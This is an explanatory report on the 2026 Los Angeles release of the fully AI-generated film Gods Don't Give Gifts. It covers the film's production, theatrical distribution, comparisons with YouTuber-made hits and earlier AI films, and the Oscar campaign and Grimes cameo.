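# The theatrical release and reception of the AI-generated film Gods Don't Give Gifts

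## What the film is and how it was made

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* is a science-fiction anthology film with a good deal of horror. All of its images were made with generative AI. Zack London, who built an online following with AI-made science-fiction shorts under the name Gossip Goblin, directed the film and wrote it with Jacob Batchelor. Edward Saatchi produced it through Fable, the AI film studio he leads, which is also behind an AI restoration of Orson Welles's 1942 drama *The Magnificent Ambersons*. The film runs 107 minutes and is rated R, according to AceShowbiz's *Grimes Voices Zayinth Alda in AI-Generated Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026).

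The film opened on Friday, 4 December 2026, at the NoHo 7 in North Hollywood, Los Angeles, part of the local Laemmle chain. That evening, CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) described the opening as the first major theatrical release of a fully AI feature. Popular AI's *Grimes is starring in an AI-generated movie* (2026), citing the film's website, reports that the Los Angeles run ends on 10 December and a wider release follows on 22 January 2027.

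### The stories and their world

The film tells four connected stories. They take place on Niiro Cradle, where people treat bodies as disposable and consciousness as a commodity, according to the trailer synopsis Young reprinted in *Trailertastic* (2026). The production notes call the period the Second Cycle of Humanity. By then, transhumanism, the use of technology to escape the limits of the human body and mind, has gone so far that people no longer look very human.

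According to Fable's publicity, a dealer sells "dreamspools" in the slums of a place called East Cinder, and Zayinth Alda, a bored aristocrat voiced by the musician Grimes, comes looking for some. A relative of Alda's invented the Substrate Migration Protocol. The film's notes don't explain the term, but "substrate" is the usual word in philosophy and science fiction for the physical stuff a mind runs on, so the protocol is presumably a way of moving a mind from a body into something else.

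In a statement that AceShowbiz printed, London described the theme less dramatically than the synopsis does. London said that the four stories follow people who use strange tools to satisfy very basic needs, while body and mind drift apart. There is no apocalypse, and the world "just bumbles onwards". The markets and machines do what their makers intended, and most people seem to prosper, but they gradually lose what a viewer today would recognize as their humanity.

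In London's description, the technology works, and the damage comes from people getting what they want from it. In most films about dangerous machines, by contrast, the machines malfunction or rebel. The published descriptions focus on bodies and minds more than on AI itself, but Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) quotes London telling CBS News that the film is "fairly critical of technology and AI". He also anticipated the obvious objection: "We're well aware that we're using AI to kind of critique AI."

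London has not played down his use of AI to protect the film's message. Studios have mostly used AI for effects, pre-production and post-production, but Cheng (2026) observed in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following* that London labeled the whole film AI-generated, at a time when critics dismiss most AI video as slop and many younger viewers resist the idea of an AI-generated movie.

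### How the crew made it

Saatchi suggested the feature. In an interview with Takahashi (2026), in *Grimes will star in AI film coming to theaters*, he said he had worked with London for some time and told him that the field had matured enough for a full-length film. Saatchi, who says he ran the first AI film festival in 2022, holds that once everyone can buy the same AI tools, artists can compete only on their vision. As a producer of AI films, he has an interest in saying so, but this view explains why he picked a director with an established style and an invented world.

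London already had a lot of practice. An earlier 20-minute short, *The Patchwright*, took four months to make, according to PJ's Newsletter, which covers AI filmmaking and interviewed London about the process. Before that, he had spent eleven months releasing two or three episodes a week set in the same fictional universe, around a hundred or more small films in total.

The best description of how the feature was made comes from a making-of documentary. The visual-effects site VFXwire wrote it up, and Popular AI drew on that account. Most of the human decisions come before anyone asks a model for a picture.

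London and Batchelor wrote the script. The crew then prepared visual references, which fix how a character or place should look, and blocked the action, or worked out where the characters stand and move in relation to the camera. Next they recorded the voices, before anyone wrote a prompt, the text instructions given to a video model. Alexandru Mihai, the animation lead, says that by the time prompting starts, the crew knows where the camera goes and what the character wants.

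The model generates the shot itself, including the faces, bodies, light, scenery and all the movement. Models of this kind turn a prompt, often with a still picture as a guide, into a short clip. The same prompt can produce a different clip each time, so the crew sorts through the results and may reject a version because a gesture comes a moment late or a glance goes in the wrong direction.

Recording the voices first is standard in animation, where animators fit mouths and gestures to a finished performance. In this film, though, a generated character may not move in time with the actor, so the editor, Razvan Ilinca, recuts the picture or the voice when they don't match. The actors include Ben Kersley, Sam Dale and Victor Tapia. Marian Balan, a Foley artist (someone who performs sounds such as footsteps and rustling cloth to match the picture), made sound effects, and London says the music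 is also human-made.

The team could work from different countries. During Grimes's recording session, for example, London joined from Stockholm while the editor and the sound engineer worked in Romania.

London says that about 31 people worked on the film and that the team put in 60-hour weeks for a year. Other reports put the crew at between 30 and 35. If all 31 people kept up those hours for all 52 weeks, they worked about 97,000 hours, or some 900 hours for each finished minute. The true figure is probably well below this, because voice actors and other specialists rarely stay on a production from start to finish. Even a quarter of that total would be a lot of labor, though it would be small for a feature with this much invented scenery. A large studio's computer-animated film commonly credits several hundred people and takes several years.

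The feature was not made dramatically faster than the short *The Patchwright*. Its 107 minutes took a year, or about nine minutes of film a month, compared with five for the short. The comparison is loose because the two productions may have had very different crews, but it is weak evidence that the models had made a feature quick to produce.

Nearly all of this testimony comes from the filmmakers, who had reasons to stress the human work. They were selling an AI film to a wary public and entering it for an Oscar in a category that defines animation by human effort. Still, they name specific people and their jobs, and they describe failures, such as the discarded versions and the recutting, that a purely promotional story might have left out.

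### What "fully AI-generated" means here

"AI-generated" describes the film's pictures. No camera filmed actors or sets for the finished images, and no animator drew or posed the characters frame by frame. The term does not mean that a machine wrote the story, spoke the lines, composed the score or assembled the film on its own. London says nobody should imagine "I clicked a button and out came a movie".

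The crew used recorded takes of actors for the voices. A voice clone, which is software trained to imitate a particular speaker, could have produced any new line the script required. But because the takes were recorded, the actor chose when to stretch a word or cut a sentence short. The actors did not control the characters' facial expressions or movements, which a model generated under the crew's direction.

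Accounts of Grimes's cameo differ. Inquisitr wrote that she makes a brief physical appearance, which suggests that someone filmed her. Popular AI describes a recorded voice with a generated face and movement, which fits the claim that AI produced every image.

London compares the method to computer-generated imagery, calling it "a new form of CGI" that lets a small team show things it could never otherwise afford. The comparison is fair in terms of cost and purpose. Audiences have long accepted films in which almost nothing on screen was physically filmed, and they do not usually say that a computer made them.

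It is weaker on control. In conventional CGI, an animator sets a character's pose at chosen moments, adjusts the timing between them, and can later move one hand without changing anything else. The computer then calculates how light falls on the result. For a generated shot, the crew describes what it wants and the model generates the movement. If the hand is wrong, the crew usually has to generate the shot again, without knowing what it will get, or cut around the mistake. London's crew directs by specifying shots beforehand and rejecting results afterwards, and does much less of the shaping in between that animators regard as their craft.

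People can disagree about how much that matters. A live-action director doesn't move an actor's hand either, and works largely by explaining, watching and asking for another take. But the actor is a person whose choices can be credited by name. Popular AI illustrates the difficulty with a moment from the Grimes scene. Her delivery of a line is plainly hers, but when her character turns and walks away, neither the credits nor the making-of documentary shows who shaped that movement. The same question could be asked about any character in the film, and the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, had to take a position on it in November 2026 when it ruled on whether the film was animation.

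### How a film reaches American theaters

Theaters in the United States belong to exhibitors, which range from owners of a single theater to national chains with thousands of screens. A distributor persuades exhibitors to book a film, pays for most of the advertising and takes a share of the ticket money. The exhibitor keeps the rest, often around half. Filmmakers without a distributor can approach theaters themselves and agree on a similar split, or they can rent the screen for a flat fee, which is known as four-walling. They then keep all the ticket money but lose money if sales don't cover the fee.

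A wide release puts a film into many theaters across the country at once. Box-office trackers commonly count a release as wide if it opens in at least about 600 theaters, and the largest studio films open in more than 4,000. A wide release is expensive because the advertising has to reach the whole country in the same week. A film can instead open in one or a few cities and expand later.

Some small openings are qualifying runs, short commercial engagements meant to meet the Academy's minimum conditions for Oscar entry. Under the general rules of recent years, a feature must play for seven consecutive days in a commercial theater in one of six American metropolitan areas, including Los Angeles. The theater must sell tickets to the public and show the film at least three times a day, with at least one screening starting between 6 and 10 p.m. The run must fall within the calendar year that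 the awards cover.

The dates of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* fit this pattern closely. Friday, 4 December to Thursday, 10 December is exactly seven days, and a film that waited for its January opening would ordinarily have missed the awards for 2026. A distributor can consider such a week a success even if few people come, because it needs the theater for eligibility.

The usual measure of a film's commercial success is its gross, the total that audiences pay for tickets before the exhibitor and distributor divide it. For most releases, distributors publish an estimate on Sunday that combines actual sales from Friday and Saturday with a forecast for the rest of the weekend, then correct it on Monday. The research company Comscore collects figures from theaters, and public sites such as Box Office Mojo and The Numbers list the totals. Small distributors don't have to take part, so a film can play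 for a week in one theater and never appear on a chart.

Trackers also divide the gross by the number of theaters to get a per-theater average, which allows some comparison between films of very different reach. This average can mislead when a release is tiny. A film that takes $20,000 in one theater averages ten times as much as a film that takes $2 million in 1,000 theaters, yet the single theater may have drawn nearly everyone in the city who wanted to go. A director with a large online following is especially likely to get a high average this way, because his most eager fans will travel to the only screen showing his film. The average is a much weaker guide to how the film would do in a thousand towns where few people have heard of him.

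## Earlier AI films and YouTubers' films in theaters

In the first half of 2026, the directors Mark Fischbach, Curry Barker and Kane Parsons, who had built their audiences on YouTube, each opened a film in more than 2,600 theaters. All three films earned many times what they cost to make. Cheng introduced London as the next creator hoping to do the same. AI-made films had much less of a track record in theaters, and some of it was discouraging.

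The figures below come from The Numbers' *Iron Lung (2026)*, *Obsession (2026)* and *Backrooms (2026)*. In the film trade, "domestic" means the United States and Canada together.

| | *Iron Lung* | *Obsession* | *Backrooms* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Mark Fischbach | Curry Barker | Kane Parsons |
| Distributor | Markiplier Studios (Fischbach's own company) | Focus Features | A24 |
| Opening date, 2026 | 30 January | 15 May | 29 May |
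| Production budget | $3 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| Theaters at opening | 3,015 | 2,615 | 3,442 |
| Opening weekend | $18.2 million | $17.2 million | $81.4 million |
| Change in second weekend | −63% | +39% | −68% |
| Domestic gross | $41.1 million | $263.5 million | $197.5 million |
| Worldwide gross | $51.2 million | $521.3 million | $400.1 million |

### Iron Lung: fans as a booking department

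Fischbach, known online as Markiplier, made his name with videos of himself playing video games and talking over them. He had 38 million YouTube subscribers by the time *Iron Lung* came out. The film adapts a 2022 horror game about a convict who has to explore an ocean of blood in a small submarine. Fischbach wrote, directed and edited the film and played the lead. He put $3 million of his own money into it, according to No Film School's *The $22 Million Gamble*.

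In TheWrap's *How Markiplier and 'Iron Lung' Turned the Box Office Upside Down*, Fischbach said he disliked the terms of the distribution deals he saw and decided to release the film himself. He expected 200 theaters at most. He posted a video listing the theaters that had agreed to show it, and in one comment underneath he told fans they could ask their local theater to show the film if that theater wasn't listed. Exhibitors got so many emails, often identically worded, that they suspected bots. Fischbach said some fans had copied each other's messages because they had never written to a company before.

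The emails were only part of the reason 3,000 theaters booked the film. Two national chains also made offers. Cinemark offered to test the film in 40 or 50 locations, and a few hours later Regal offered its whole circuit, with popcorn buckets and themed snacks. Regal's head of content, Brooks LeBoeuf, told TheWrap that two members of his team were Markiplier fans and had persuaded him. Regal was already looking for unusual films and events, at a time when Hollywood was releasing about a fifth fewer films in theaters than before the pandemic. Once Regal announced the release, the fans spread the news for free, and LeBoeuf said they "did the work of what multimillion marketing budgets do".

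*Meet the millennial YouTuber whose horror movie is beating Melania Trump* (Angelo, 2026) compared *Iron Lung*'s result with that of *Melania*, a documentary about the first lady that opened the same weekend. Amazon MGM Studios reportedly spent $35 million marketing *Melania*, but *Iron Lung* easily outsold it with almost no marketing. TheWrap called *Iron Lung*'s opening the largest ever for a self-distributed film.

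Self-distribution also let Fischbach keep more of the ticket revenue. No Film School reports that he split ticket sales evenly with the theaters, which would make his share of the domestic gross about $20 million before release costs. A distributor would have deducted a fee and its advertising costs from that share before paying him.

TCU's *Schieffer Faculty Expert Breaks Down Iron Lung's Box Office Disruption* presents the film as a challenge to the assumption that a feature needs a studio. Fischbach did release it without one, but he still needed a national chain to commit early. A self-released film without an advocate inside a chain might not have expanded beyond Cinemark's 50 theaters.

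He also had an enormous following. If tickets cost about $12 on average, the domestic gross represents about 3.4 million tickets, or roughly one for every eleven subscribers. This measure is crude, since many subscribers live abroad and some fans went more than once. At the same rate, a creator with four million followers would gross a little over $4 million, but only if theaters booked the film just as widely.

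Not every large YouTube following turns out for a film as Fischbach's did. TheWrap's interviewer mentioned Dude Perfect, a hugely popular YouTube group whose live-tour film made only about $500,000 in theaters. Fischbach called his own case "very exceptional". He thinks his fans came because they had followed him personally for years, from clumsy early sketches to bigger productions, and wanted to see how far he could get.

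Markiplier's film took 44 percent of its domestic gross in its first weekend, and by its fifth it was down to 521 theaters. That decline fits an audience of existing fans who mostly went straight away, with fewer new viewers after that.

### Obsession and Backrooms: online directors with studios behind them

Barker and Parsons also came from YouTube, but they reached theaters by a more traditional route. Their online work served partly as an audition. Frank's *Horror! A24's Youngest Director Ever Started on YouTube* describes studios searching online for directors in their teens and twenties.

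Barker and his collaborator Cooper Tomlinson posted comedy sketches on YouTube and TikTok. Barker's 2023 horror short *The Chair* interested a production company. He also made *Milk & Serial*, a found-footage horror film, for $800. When he couldn't find a distributor, he put it on YouTube, where it went viral and got him an agent. Coyle (2026) recounts this history in *'Obsession' is a sensation* and puts the cost of Barker's film *Obsession* at $750,000, somewhat below the figure in the table. The film, about a man whose wish for his crush's love goes horribly wrong, premiered at the Toronto International Film Festival in 2025. Focus Features won a bidding war for it there with a $15 million offer, about twenty times its cost.

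Focus then paid to reach young people online beyond Barker's existing followers. On Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, it ran an advertisement in the form of a seven-minute escape game set in the main character's apartment. Marketing Brew's *How Focus Features is building deeper film engagement on gaming platforms* reports more than a million plays in just over a week and 200,000 clicks through to buy tickets. Even if every click had led to the sale of one $12 ticket, the game would have accounted for $2.4 million of the film's $17.2 million opening.

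More surprisingly, the film grossed 39 percent more in its second weekend than in its first, and more again in its third. Memorial Day helped the second weekend but cannot explain the third. The opening weekend made up less than 7 percent of the total domestic gross. Barker's followers could have filled many seats in the first few days, but a run like this depends on people who had probably never heard of him and went because someone recommended the film.

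*Backrooms* began with an internet legend about an endless maze of dull yellow rooms, inspired by a photograph posted anonymously in 2019. Parsons turned the legend into a web series using Blender, a free 3D graphics program. The production companies of directors James Wan and Shawn Levy noticed the series, and the feature film stars Chiwetel Ejiofor and Renate Reinsve. Parsons was 20 when it opened. *Low-budget films from YouTubers beat 'Star Wars' heavyweight at the box office* (Bahr, 2026) reports sold-out shows and exit polls in which 44 percent of the audience was under 21.

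A24 designed the campaign for people who already enjoyed analyzing the series. According to the marketing blog Media Shower, it released a fake furniture-store commercial in the style of an old videotape, with a working fax number. Fans who tried the number found a flyer from the film's world and shared it. These materials looked homemade, but nss magazine puts the film's American marketing at a few tens of millions of dollars, several times the production budget.

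*Backrooms* had an opening more than four times as large as *Iron Lung*'s, but its ticket sales fell just as sharply in the second weekend. Audiences had given it a B− in exit polls by the research firm CinemaScore, a poor grade for a hit, though many critics liked it. A following and a good campaign can fill theaters for the opening weekend, but how long a film lasts after that depends more on word of mouth.

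*Obsession* and *Backrooms* are weak precedents for *Gods Don't Give Gifts* because both had well-known distributors and paid campaigns, and opened in thousands of theaters. Stereogum's *Of Course Grimes Is In The First AI Film* (2026) reported in November that London was distributing his film independently. *Iron Lung* is the closer match, and Saatchi has made the same comparison.

Unlike *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, all three hits, even *Iron Lung*, are live-action films with human actors on screen, so exhibitors can't tell from them whether an online audience will pay to watch generated images. Fischbach advised new filmmakers in TheWrap to embrace new technology, but added, "I'm not talking about AI here."

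### AI-made films on the big screen

AI-made shorts had played in ordinary American theaters before 2026. In August 2025 Runway, a company that sells video-generation software, showed shorts from its annual AI film festival at IMAX theaters in ten American cities. These were special screenings for people who had chosen to see AI work.

The first Chinese feature in this history was *The Reunion Journey*, an animated film about two giant pandas, which had a test screening in Beijing on 20 December 2025. Wan, in *China's first AI generated animated film hits the big screen*, describes it as the country's first animated feature to use AI throughout its production. Ma Teng directed it, and the state broadcaster China Media Group was among the producers. Test screenings are held to gather reactions before a release, so this one doesn't measure demand.

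The clearest American example of an exhibitor's attitude toward AI films came in February 2026, when AMC declined to show the short *Thanksgiving Day* in its theaters. The film, by the Kazakhstani filmmaker Igor Alferov, follows a bear and his platypus assistant through space in a ship that looks like a dumpster. Alferov made it with Google's Gemini 3.1 and Nano Banana Pro and won the first Frame Forward AI Animated Film Festival. The prize included a two-week theatrical run, according to Daily Dot's *AMC won't play AI short film "Thanksgiving Day" in its theaters*. Alferov expected it to be the first AI-generated film to play nationwide, according to PetaPixel's *AI Film is Pulled From Theaters Following Backlash* (2026).

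Screenvision Media, which sells the advertising shown before films, had arranged to put the short in that slot, so the theaters had not selected it themselves. Cartoon Brew calls the arrangement "pay-to-play". When the plan leaked, people who objected to it criticized AMC, the largest American chain. AMC replied that it had no part in the project, that Screenvision supplied fewer than 30 percent of its US locations, and that none of them would show the film.

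AMC, a major chain, refused to show an AI-made short before London's film was released, but the refusal was narrower than the headlines suggested. AMC had not booked the short, which would have played to people who had bought tickets for something else, whereas customers choose to pay for a feature. The chain announced no rule against AI films. Screenvision also served other exhibitors, including Classic Cinemas and the TCL Chinese Theatres, but Cartoon Brew could not establish whether any of them would show the short.

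The dispute shows how much online opinion can affect what theaters show. Weeks after emails from fans helped get *Iron Lung* onto thousands of screens, complaints from people who disliked AI helped keep a short out of theaters. A director in London's position could face both kinds of campaign at once, and the chains would have to guess which group buys more tickets.

On 27 April 2026 Bona Film Group, a well-known Chinese film company, announced that regulators had licensed its AI feature *Sanxingdui: Future Memories* for public screening. According to RADII's *China's First AI-Generated Sci-Fi Film Hits Cinemas*, Bona made the 90-minute film with Jimeng, a video tool from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Caixin's *Bona Film Wins Approval for China's First AI Movie in Theaters* (2026) adds that the authorities classified it as animation because they had not yet created separate censorship arrangements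 for AI films. Seven months later the Academy decided that London's film was not animation.

Caixin reported on a license, before there were ticket sales to report. The success of *Niu Lai*, a much-discussed Chinese hit of 2026, suggests that AI was hardly a selling point in China. The crudely animated homemade film about a baby cow reportedly cost only thousands of dollars. Oman Observer's *Low-budget film sparks China box-office revolt* links its success to young people's rejection of slick marketing and AI. It's hard to know how much weight to give this, because people may have liked the cow, or the joke of making a hit out of something so rough, without thinking about AI at all. Still, *Niu Lai* drew a crowd with crude animation and no video model, which weakens the argument that small teams need AI to compete.

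The American director Steven Soderbergh, who won an Oscar for *Traffic*, brought a documentary about John Lennon that used AI to the Cannes Film Festival in 2026. Tom Breihan wrote in Stereogum that critics there "viciously panned" it. Breihan is openly hostile to AI films and gives the verdict in a single line, so his article is better evidence that the reviews were bad than of what the critics objected to. A documentary about a real and much-loved musician also raises problems that London's invented world does not, because viewers may feel that generated pictures falsify the record or disrespect the dead.

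### Was Gods Don't Give Gifts the first?

Takahashi introduced the film as the first AI film to come to theaters, without specifying a country or length. That is wrong, because Runway's program had already put AI shorts into IMAX theaters and *The Reunion Journey* had played to an audience in Beijing. Stereogum noted that AI-generated films had screened abroad and wrote that this was "apparently" the first to get a US release. Cheng also called it the first in the US, but without the "apparently".

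CBS News and The Hollywood Reporter narrowed the claim to the first "major" release of a "fully" AI feature. The Hollywood Reporter also added the qualifier "as far as anyone can tell", which Inquisitr repeated.

The word "feature" excludes *Thanksgiving Day* and the Runway shorts. "Fully" excludes films that use AI for some of their images, such as Soderbergh's, and there may be many. Janice Min, who runs the Hollywood media company Ankler Media, told Business Insider, in comments that PetaPixel reprinted, that every studio and streamer was using AI and that studios were lying about how much. She did not list any titles, but if she is even partly right, American audiences had been paying to see some generated images for a while, and London differs in using more AI and in admitting it.

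"Major" excludes festival showings, test screenings, one-night events and small runs in rented theaters, which would be the hardest cases to find. A weekend run in a rented theater, for instance, may never appear on a box-office chart. Someone may well have shown an AI-generated feature to a paying American audience before December 2026 without a national reporter noticing, but a small showing like that would not make the claim false.

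London's release of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* was major in the attention it got and in the plan for a wide release in January, but the film opened in a single theater. *Iron Lung*, which Fischbach also released himself, opened in 3,015.

CBS News also did not name a country. If *Sanxingdui: Future Memories* opened commercially in China before December, it has a better claim to being first worldwide, since it came from an established film company and had a license for public screening. According to RADII's headline, the film was already in cinemas, but the article describes the license. The Hollywood Reporter's claim covers only US theaters, so an earlier release in China would not contradict it.

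*Gods Don't Give Gifts* is probably the first fully AI-generated feature to open in an American theater for a regular ticketed run, with a wide release scheduled to follow.

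## Selling the film to audiences and theaters, October and November 2026

In October and November, London and Saatchi told the public that they were bringing an AI film to theaters and hoped to win an Oscar with it. Saatchi described it to theaters as a human-made animated film. Both descriptions have some truth in them.

### The October trailer and the Oscar bid

Fable originally planned to open the film on 30 October, the day before Halloween. On 12 October, the Polish-language article *Gods Don’t Give Gifts to nowe science fiction, za które odpowiada AI* (Krajewski, 2026) reported, citing Variety, that the studio had moved the opening to 4 December to prepare a campaign for the Oscar for best animated feature. Both dates fall in 2026, so the Oscars' calendar-year rule alone did not require the move. The delay gave Fable five more weeks to advertise and hold screenings, but it meant missing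 the Halloween weekend with a film that contains a lot of horror.

The trailer was already playing in American theaters. Fable also planned posters in multiplexes, billboards in Los Angeles, presentations for critics and special screenings for Academy members. Awards campaigns commonly use Los Angeles billboards because many Academy members live and work there, and the billboards also reach ordinary moviegoers.

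Saatchi told Variety that he had spent five years wondering when an AI film would win an Oscar, and that this was the first with a real chance of a nomination. He compared its ambitions to those of Pixar's *Toy Story* (1995), the first computer-animated feature, but warned that London's film was much darker. London talked more about independence, saying that AI had let him put his stories on screen with few intermediaries or committees. He said a small team had been able to fill in a huge world, down to the background extras' battered sneakers.

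By then the film also had an R rating, for violence. Cartoon Contender's *Gods Don't Give Gifts* (2026) called it the first AI film to receive a rating from the Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the big studios. This is a modest distinction, since the association rates films whose makers submit them. Its raters consider things like violence, sex and language, so the R implies no view on AI. Filmmakers who want a wide release usually get a rating because many chains are reluctant to book a film without one. An R is a drawback for a director with a young online following, since anyone under 17 has to bring a parent or adult guardian.

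Nick Spake, who runs Cartoon Contender, predicted that the film would not be nominated, because animators disliked AI too much and the competition included *Toy Story 5* and *Wildwood*. In November, the Academy ruled the film ineligible for the category. The bid still had some publicity value. A little-known director's first feature seldom gets national coverage two months before it opens, but an AI film's Oscar bid was an easy story to write.

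### Grimes joins the cast

On 5 November Fable announced that Grimes would play Zayinth Alda, the bored aristocrat. Takahashi's article and Cheng's first article on the film both appeared at 9 a.m. Los Angeles time, which suggests Fable gave reporters the news in advance and set a publication time. Her part is a cameo, though some headlines said she would star in the film. mxdwn Movies' *AI-Generated Movie Includes Performance By Grimes* (2026) described the role as her first appearance in a movie.

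Accounts differ on how Grimes joined the film. Dellinger (2026), drawing on Variety, reports in *Grimes Shows Off Her Acting Chops in New AI Movie* that she followed London on X and praised some of his AI work there, and that he asked her on the site whether she wanted to be in one of his projects. mxdwn Movies wrote that he approached her through mutual acquaintances. Both could be true if the public exchange came first and friends arranged the rest.

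Accounts of how the role originated are harder to reconcile. London told Takahashi that "we created the character of Zayinth Alda for her", but Popular AI, also citing Variety, reports that London and Batchelor rewrote an existing role for her. They dropped the character's British accent, which according to Dellinger leaves Alda as the only character without one. The second account is probably closer to what happened, because it is more specific and less convenient for the film's publicity.

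Grimes recorded her lines at home in Los Angeles and helped design Alda's mechanical-looking mask. London and her spokesperson both said she authorized the film's AI-generated likeness of her without payment.

Grimes gave similar permission in 2023, when she invited musicians to release songs using an AI version of her voice in exchange for half of the royalties. This time she asked for no money for her likeness, though the reported terms don't specify whether she was paid for the recording session or what the filmmakers may do with her face after this film. Popular AI asks whether an actor in her position would be asked for permission and paid again if the producer wanted to use the same face in a sequel.

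Fable suggested in a press release that more films would pair a real actor's voice with an AI likeness, according to gen-ai.news' *Grimes is going to star in an AI movie* (2026). Fable would benefit if they did. Grimes's participation is weak evidence that other actors will agree, because she is a wealthy musician who has promoted AI for years and doesn't depend on acting for a living. Actors who do would be giving away part of what they sell, and union rules would also limit the terms on many productions.

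Films normally send their stars to talk shows and premieres, which a generated character can't attend. Dellinger mocked this problem by asking how the "completely fabricated star" of a hit AI film would host *Saturday Night Live*. Grimes solved it for the campaign by giving the film a recognizable face, and she gave music sites a reason to write about it. She also brought her own audience, which Takahashi put at over four billion views and streams.

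### Times Square and the press

The advertising had reached New York by early November. gen-ai.news' *AI Movie ‘Gods Don’t Give Gifts’ Gets Serious with AI-Generated Grimes Cameo* (2026), a summary of an IndieWire report, describes Times Square billboards and the Oscar screenings, and treats them as a sign that the filmmakers were behaving like any independent team with awards ambitions. The billboards are weak evidence of a large budget. Slots of a few seconds on some digital screens there cost under $100, and a photograph of a billboard can bring a film more publicity than the people who walk past it.

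The film did not open in New York in December, despite the billboards there. In October Cartoon Contender had expected a general release on 4 December, and Takahashi wrote that a run in "U.S. cinemas" would begin that day. By the end of November the film's website listed only the Los Angeles week before January. It's unclear whether Fable had planned this from the start, which would be an ordinary awards strategy, or had failed to book more theaters in time, which would mean that exhibitors had been harder to convince than the publicity implied.

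Much of the press reaction to the Grimes news was scornful. Tom Breihan wrote in Stereogum that "various moneyed interests" still believed people wanted AI movies despite overwhelming evidence that they didn't. He found the trailer incomprehensible and joked that it made him want to call in sick and lie down. He also asked whether a cameo in an AI film requires any acting, or only permission for someone to type your name into a prompt. The recording session is a partial answer, but his confusion was reasonable and probably common.

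Dellinger objected in more detail, pointing out that the YouTubers who had hits earlier in the year had hired actors, costume artists and set dressers, and that audiences had discovered a new star, Inde Navarrette, in *Obsession*. London's film looked to Dellinger like a cynical attempt to follow them without making anything. That judgment leaves out the voice actors, the editor and the rest of London's crew. Dellinger's point about discovery is stronger, because part of the appeal of *Obsession* was watching an unknown person be very good, and generated faces can't offer that.

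Other coverage was cooler. Cheng treated the film as a test of whether audiences would accept AI-generated movies, and mxdwn Movies described the plot as "ostensibly" about cyborgs. In a reply to skeptics quoted by gen-ai.news, London said it would be "disingenuous to write it all off" as a stunt.

Breihan and Dellinger were responding to a trailer, a clip and a press release, so their articles are evidence of reactions to the idea of the film rather than to the film itself. Hostile coverage like this may not have reduced ticket sales much, because people who dislike AI films on principle were never likely to go and London's fans already knew his work. But it could put off people who had never heard of him, and a wide release needs many of them to attend.

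### What Saatchi told the theaters

Saatchi told The Hollywood Reporter that the first phase of the work is making exhibitors comfortable, and that the team presents the film to theaters as animation because it fits more naturally there. "So we're calling it animation," he said. Inquisitr published the remark on 4 December, after the Academy had ruled that the film was not animation. Saatchi also stresses to skeptical exhibitors that humans created the story and produced the film.

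Theaters can call the film "animation" regardless of the Academy's view. Programmers can see from the label that the film has no live actors, and the box office can print it beside the title. But American theaters mostly associate animation with families, and this film is violent and rated R. Other R-rated animated films have found audiences. The Japanese film *Demon Slayer: Infinity Castle* earned more than $100 million in the United States and Canada in 2025, but it continued a series with millions of fans.

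"Human-made" is the weaker half of the pitch. It fairly describes the script and voices but is misleading about the pictures, which are what customers will argue about. The label is also unlikely to protect a theater for long, because London has advertised the film as AI and the press has almost always described it that way. London himself seems torn, telling The Hollywood Reporter that he doesn't want to hide the AI, but that once you mention it, "it sucks all the air out of the room".

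Exhibitors have to worry about complaints as well as empty seats. PetaPixel reported that AMC faced a lot of anger in February over an AI short it had not chosen to show. A manager who books London's feature can't say that someone else chose it. Calling the film animation does little to reduce the risk of complaints, but strong ticket sales would make that risk easier to accept, so the more important part of Saatchi's pitch is about demand.

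Saatchi compares the film's commercial prospects to those of *Iron Lung*, Fischbach's self-released hit. "Zack has over a billion views," he said. Inquisitr adds that London has more than 1.5 million Instagram followers and that his fans include Elon Musk and the director Daniel Kwan. The Hollywood Reporter wrote that some big chains had said they would play the film, but it didn't name them or give a number of theaters. *Iron Lung* had much firmer early support from Regal, which offered its whole circuit.

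The filmmakers have also copied the fan campaign that helped *Iron Lung*, but made it more organized. Fans can vote on a web page for the film to request a screening in their city. Each person gets one vote and must give an email address, city and country. A live map shows where demand is highest, and a leaderboard ranks the fans who recruit the most voters. Everyone who votes unlocks a secret clip. According to the page, the cities with the most requests will get the team's attention first when the worldwide release begins on 22 January.

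Fischbach's fans emailed theaters themselves, while London's fans register with the filmmakers, who can then show a chain how many people asked for the film near each of its theaters. This is useful information that view counts don't provide. But voting is free, takes less than a minute and comes with a reward, so a thousand votes in a city might lead to far fewer than a thousand ticket sales.

### How many tickets a following might buy

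A billion views could come from far fewer than a billion people, because each play counts as a view. If London had posted 200 clips, a billion views would average five million per clip, and largely the same people could have watched them all. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube's short-video feed start clips automatically as people scroll and count a view when the clip starts. The total therefore includes people who swipe past after a second, and a fan who watches the same clip ten times adds ten views.

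The trailer's viewing figures have similar problems. Saatchi told Takahashi that it had 16 million views across platforms and was among the year's five most viewed trailers on the X account of Fandango, which sells movie tickets online. But people also share trailers because they hate them, and Breihan embedded this one in an article making fun of it.

Followers are a better starting point, because each of them at least chose to follow the account. The table below illustrates, but does not forecast, how many tickets London would sell if a given share of 1.5 million Instagram followers each bought one $12 ticket. The last row uses a share of about 9 percent, the ratio of *Iron Lung*'s ticket sales in the United States and Canada to Fischbach's YouTube subscribers.

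| Share of followers who buy a ticket | Tickets | Gross | Per theater, 1,000 theaters | Per theater, 100 theaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15,000 | $180,000 | 15 | 150 |
| 5% | 75,000 | $900,000 | 75 | 750 |
| 9% (the *Iron Lung* ratio) | 134,000 | $1.6 million | 134 | 1,340 |

If all of these people went on the opening weekend and 1,000 theaters each showed the film four times a day, 1 percent of the followers would mean about one person at each showing, and 5 percent would mean six. *Iron Lung* sold around 500 tickets per theater in its first weekend. To match that in 1,000 theaters, London would have to sell half a million tickets, or one for every three of his Instagram followers.

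Even these figures are generous, because they include followers who live too far from an American theater to attend. Most Instagram users live outside the United States, and London's following may be even more international than most because clips of strange creatures and cities need little translation. Saatchi's figures aren't broken down by country. If 40 percent of the followers were American, the first two rows would shrink to 6,000 and 30,000 tickets, or 6 and 30 per theater in a release of 1,000 theaters. Followers elsewhere could add to ticket sales only if the film opened in their countries, which is a good reason for the voting page to ask where voters live.

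In other respects the table is too pessimistic. London has viewers on YouTube and other platforms who don't follow him on Instagram, fans bring friends, and Grimes has followers of her own. The *Iron Lung* ratio already accounts for some of this, because many people who saw that film had presumably never subscribed to Fischbach.
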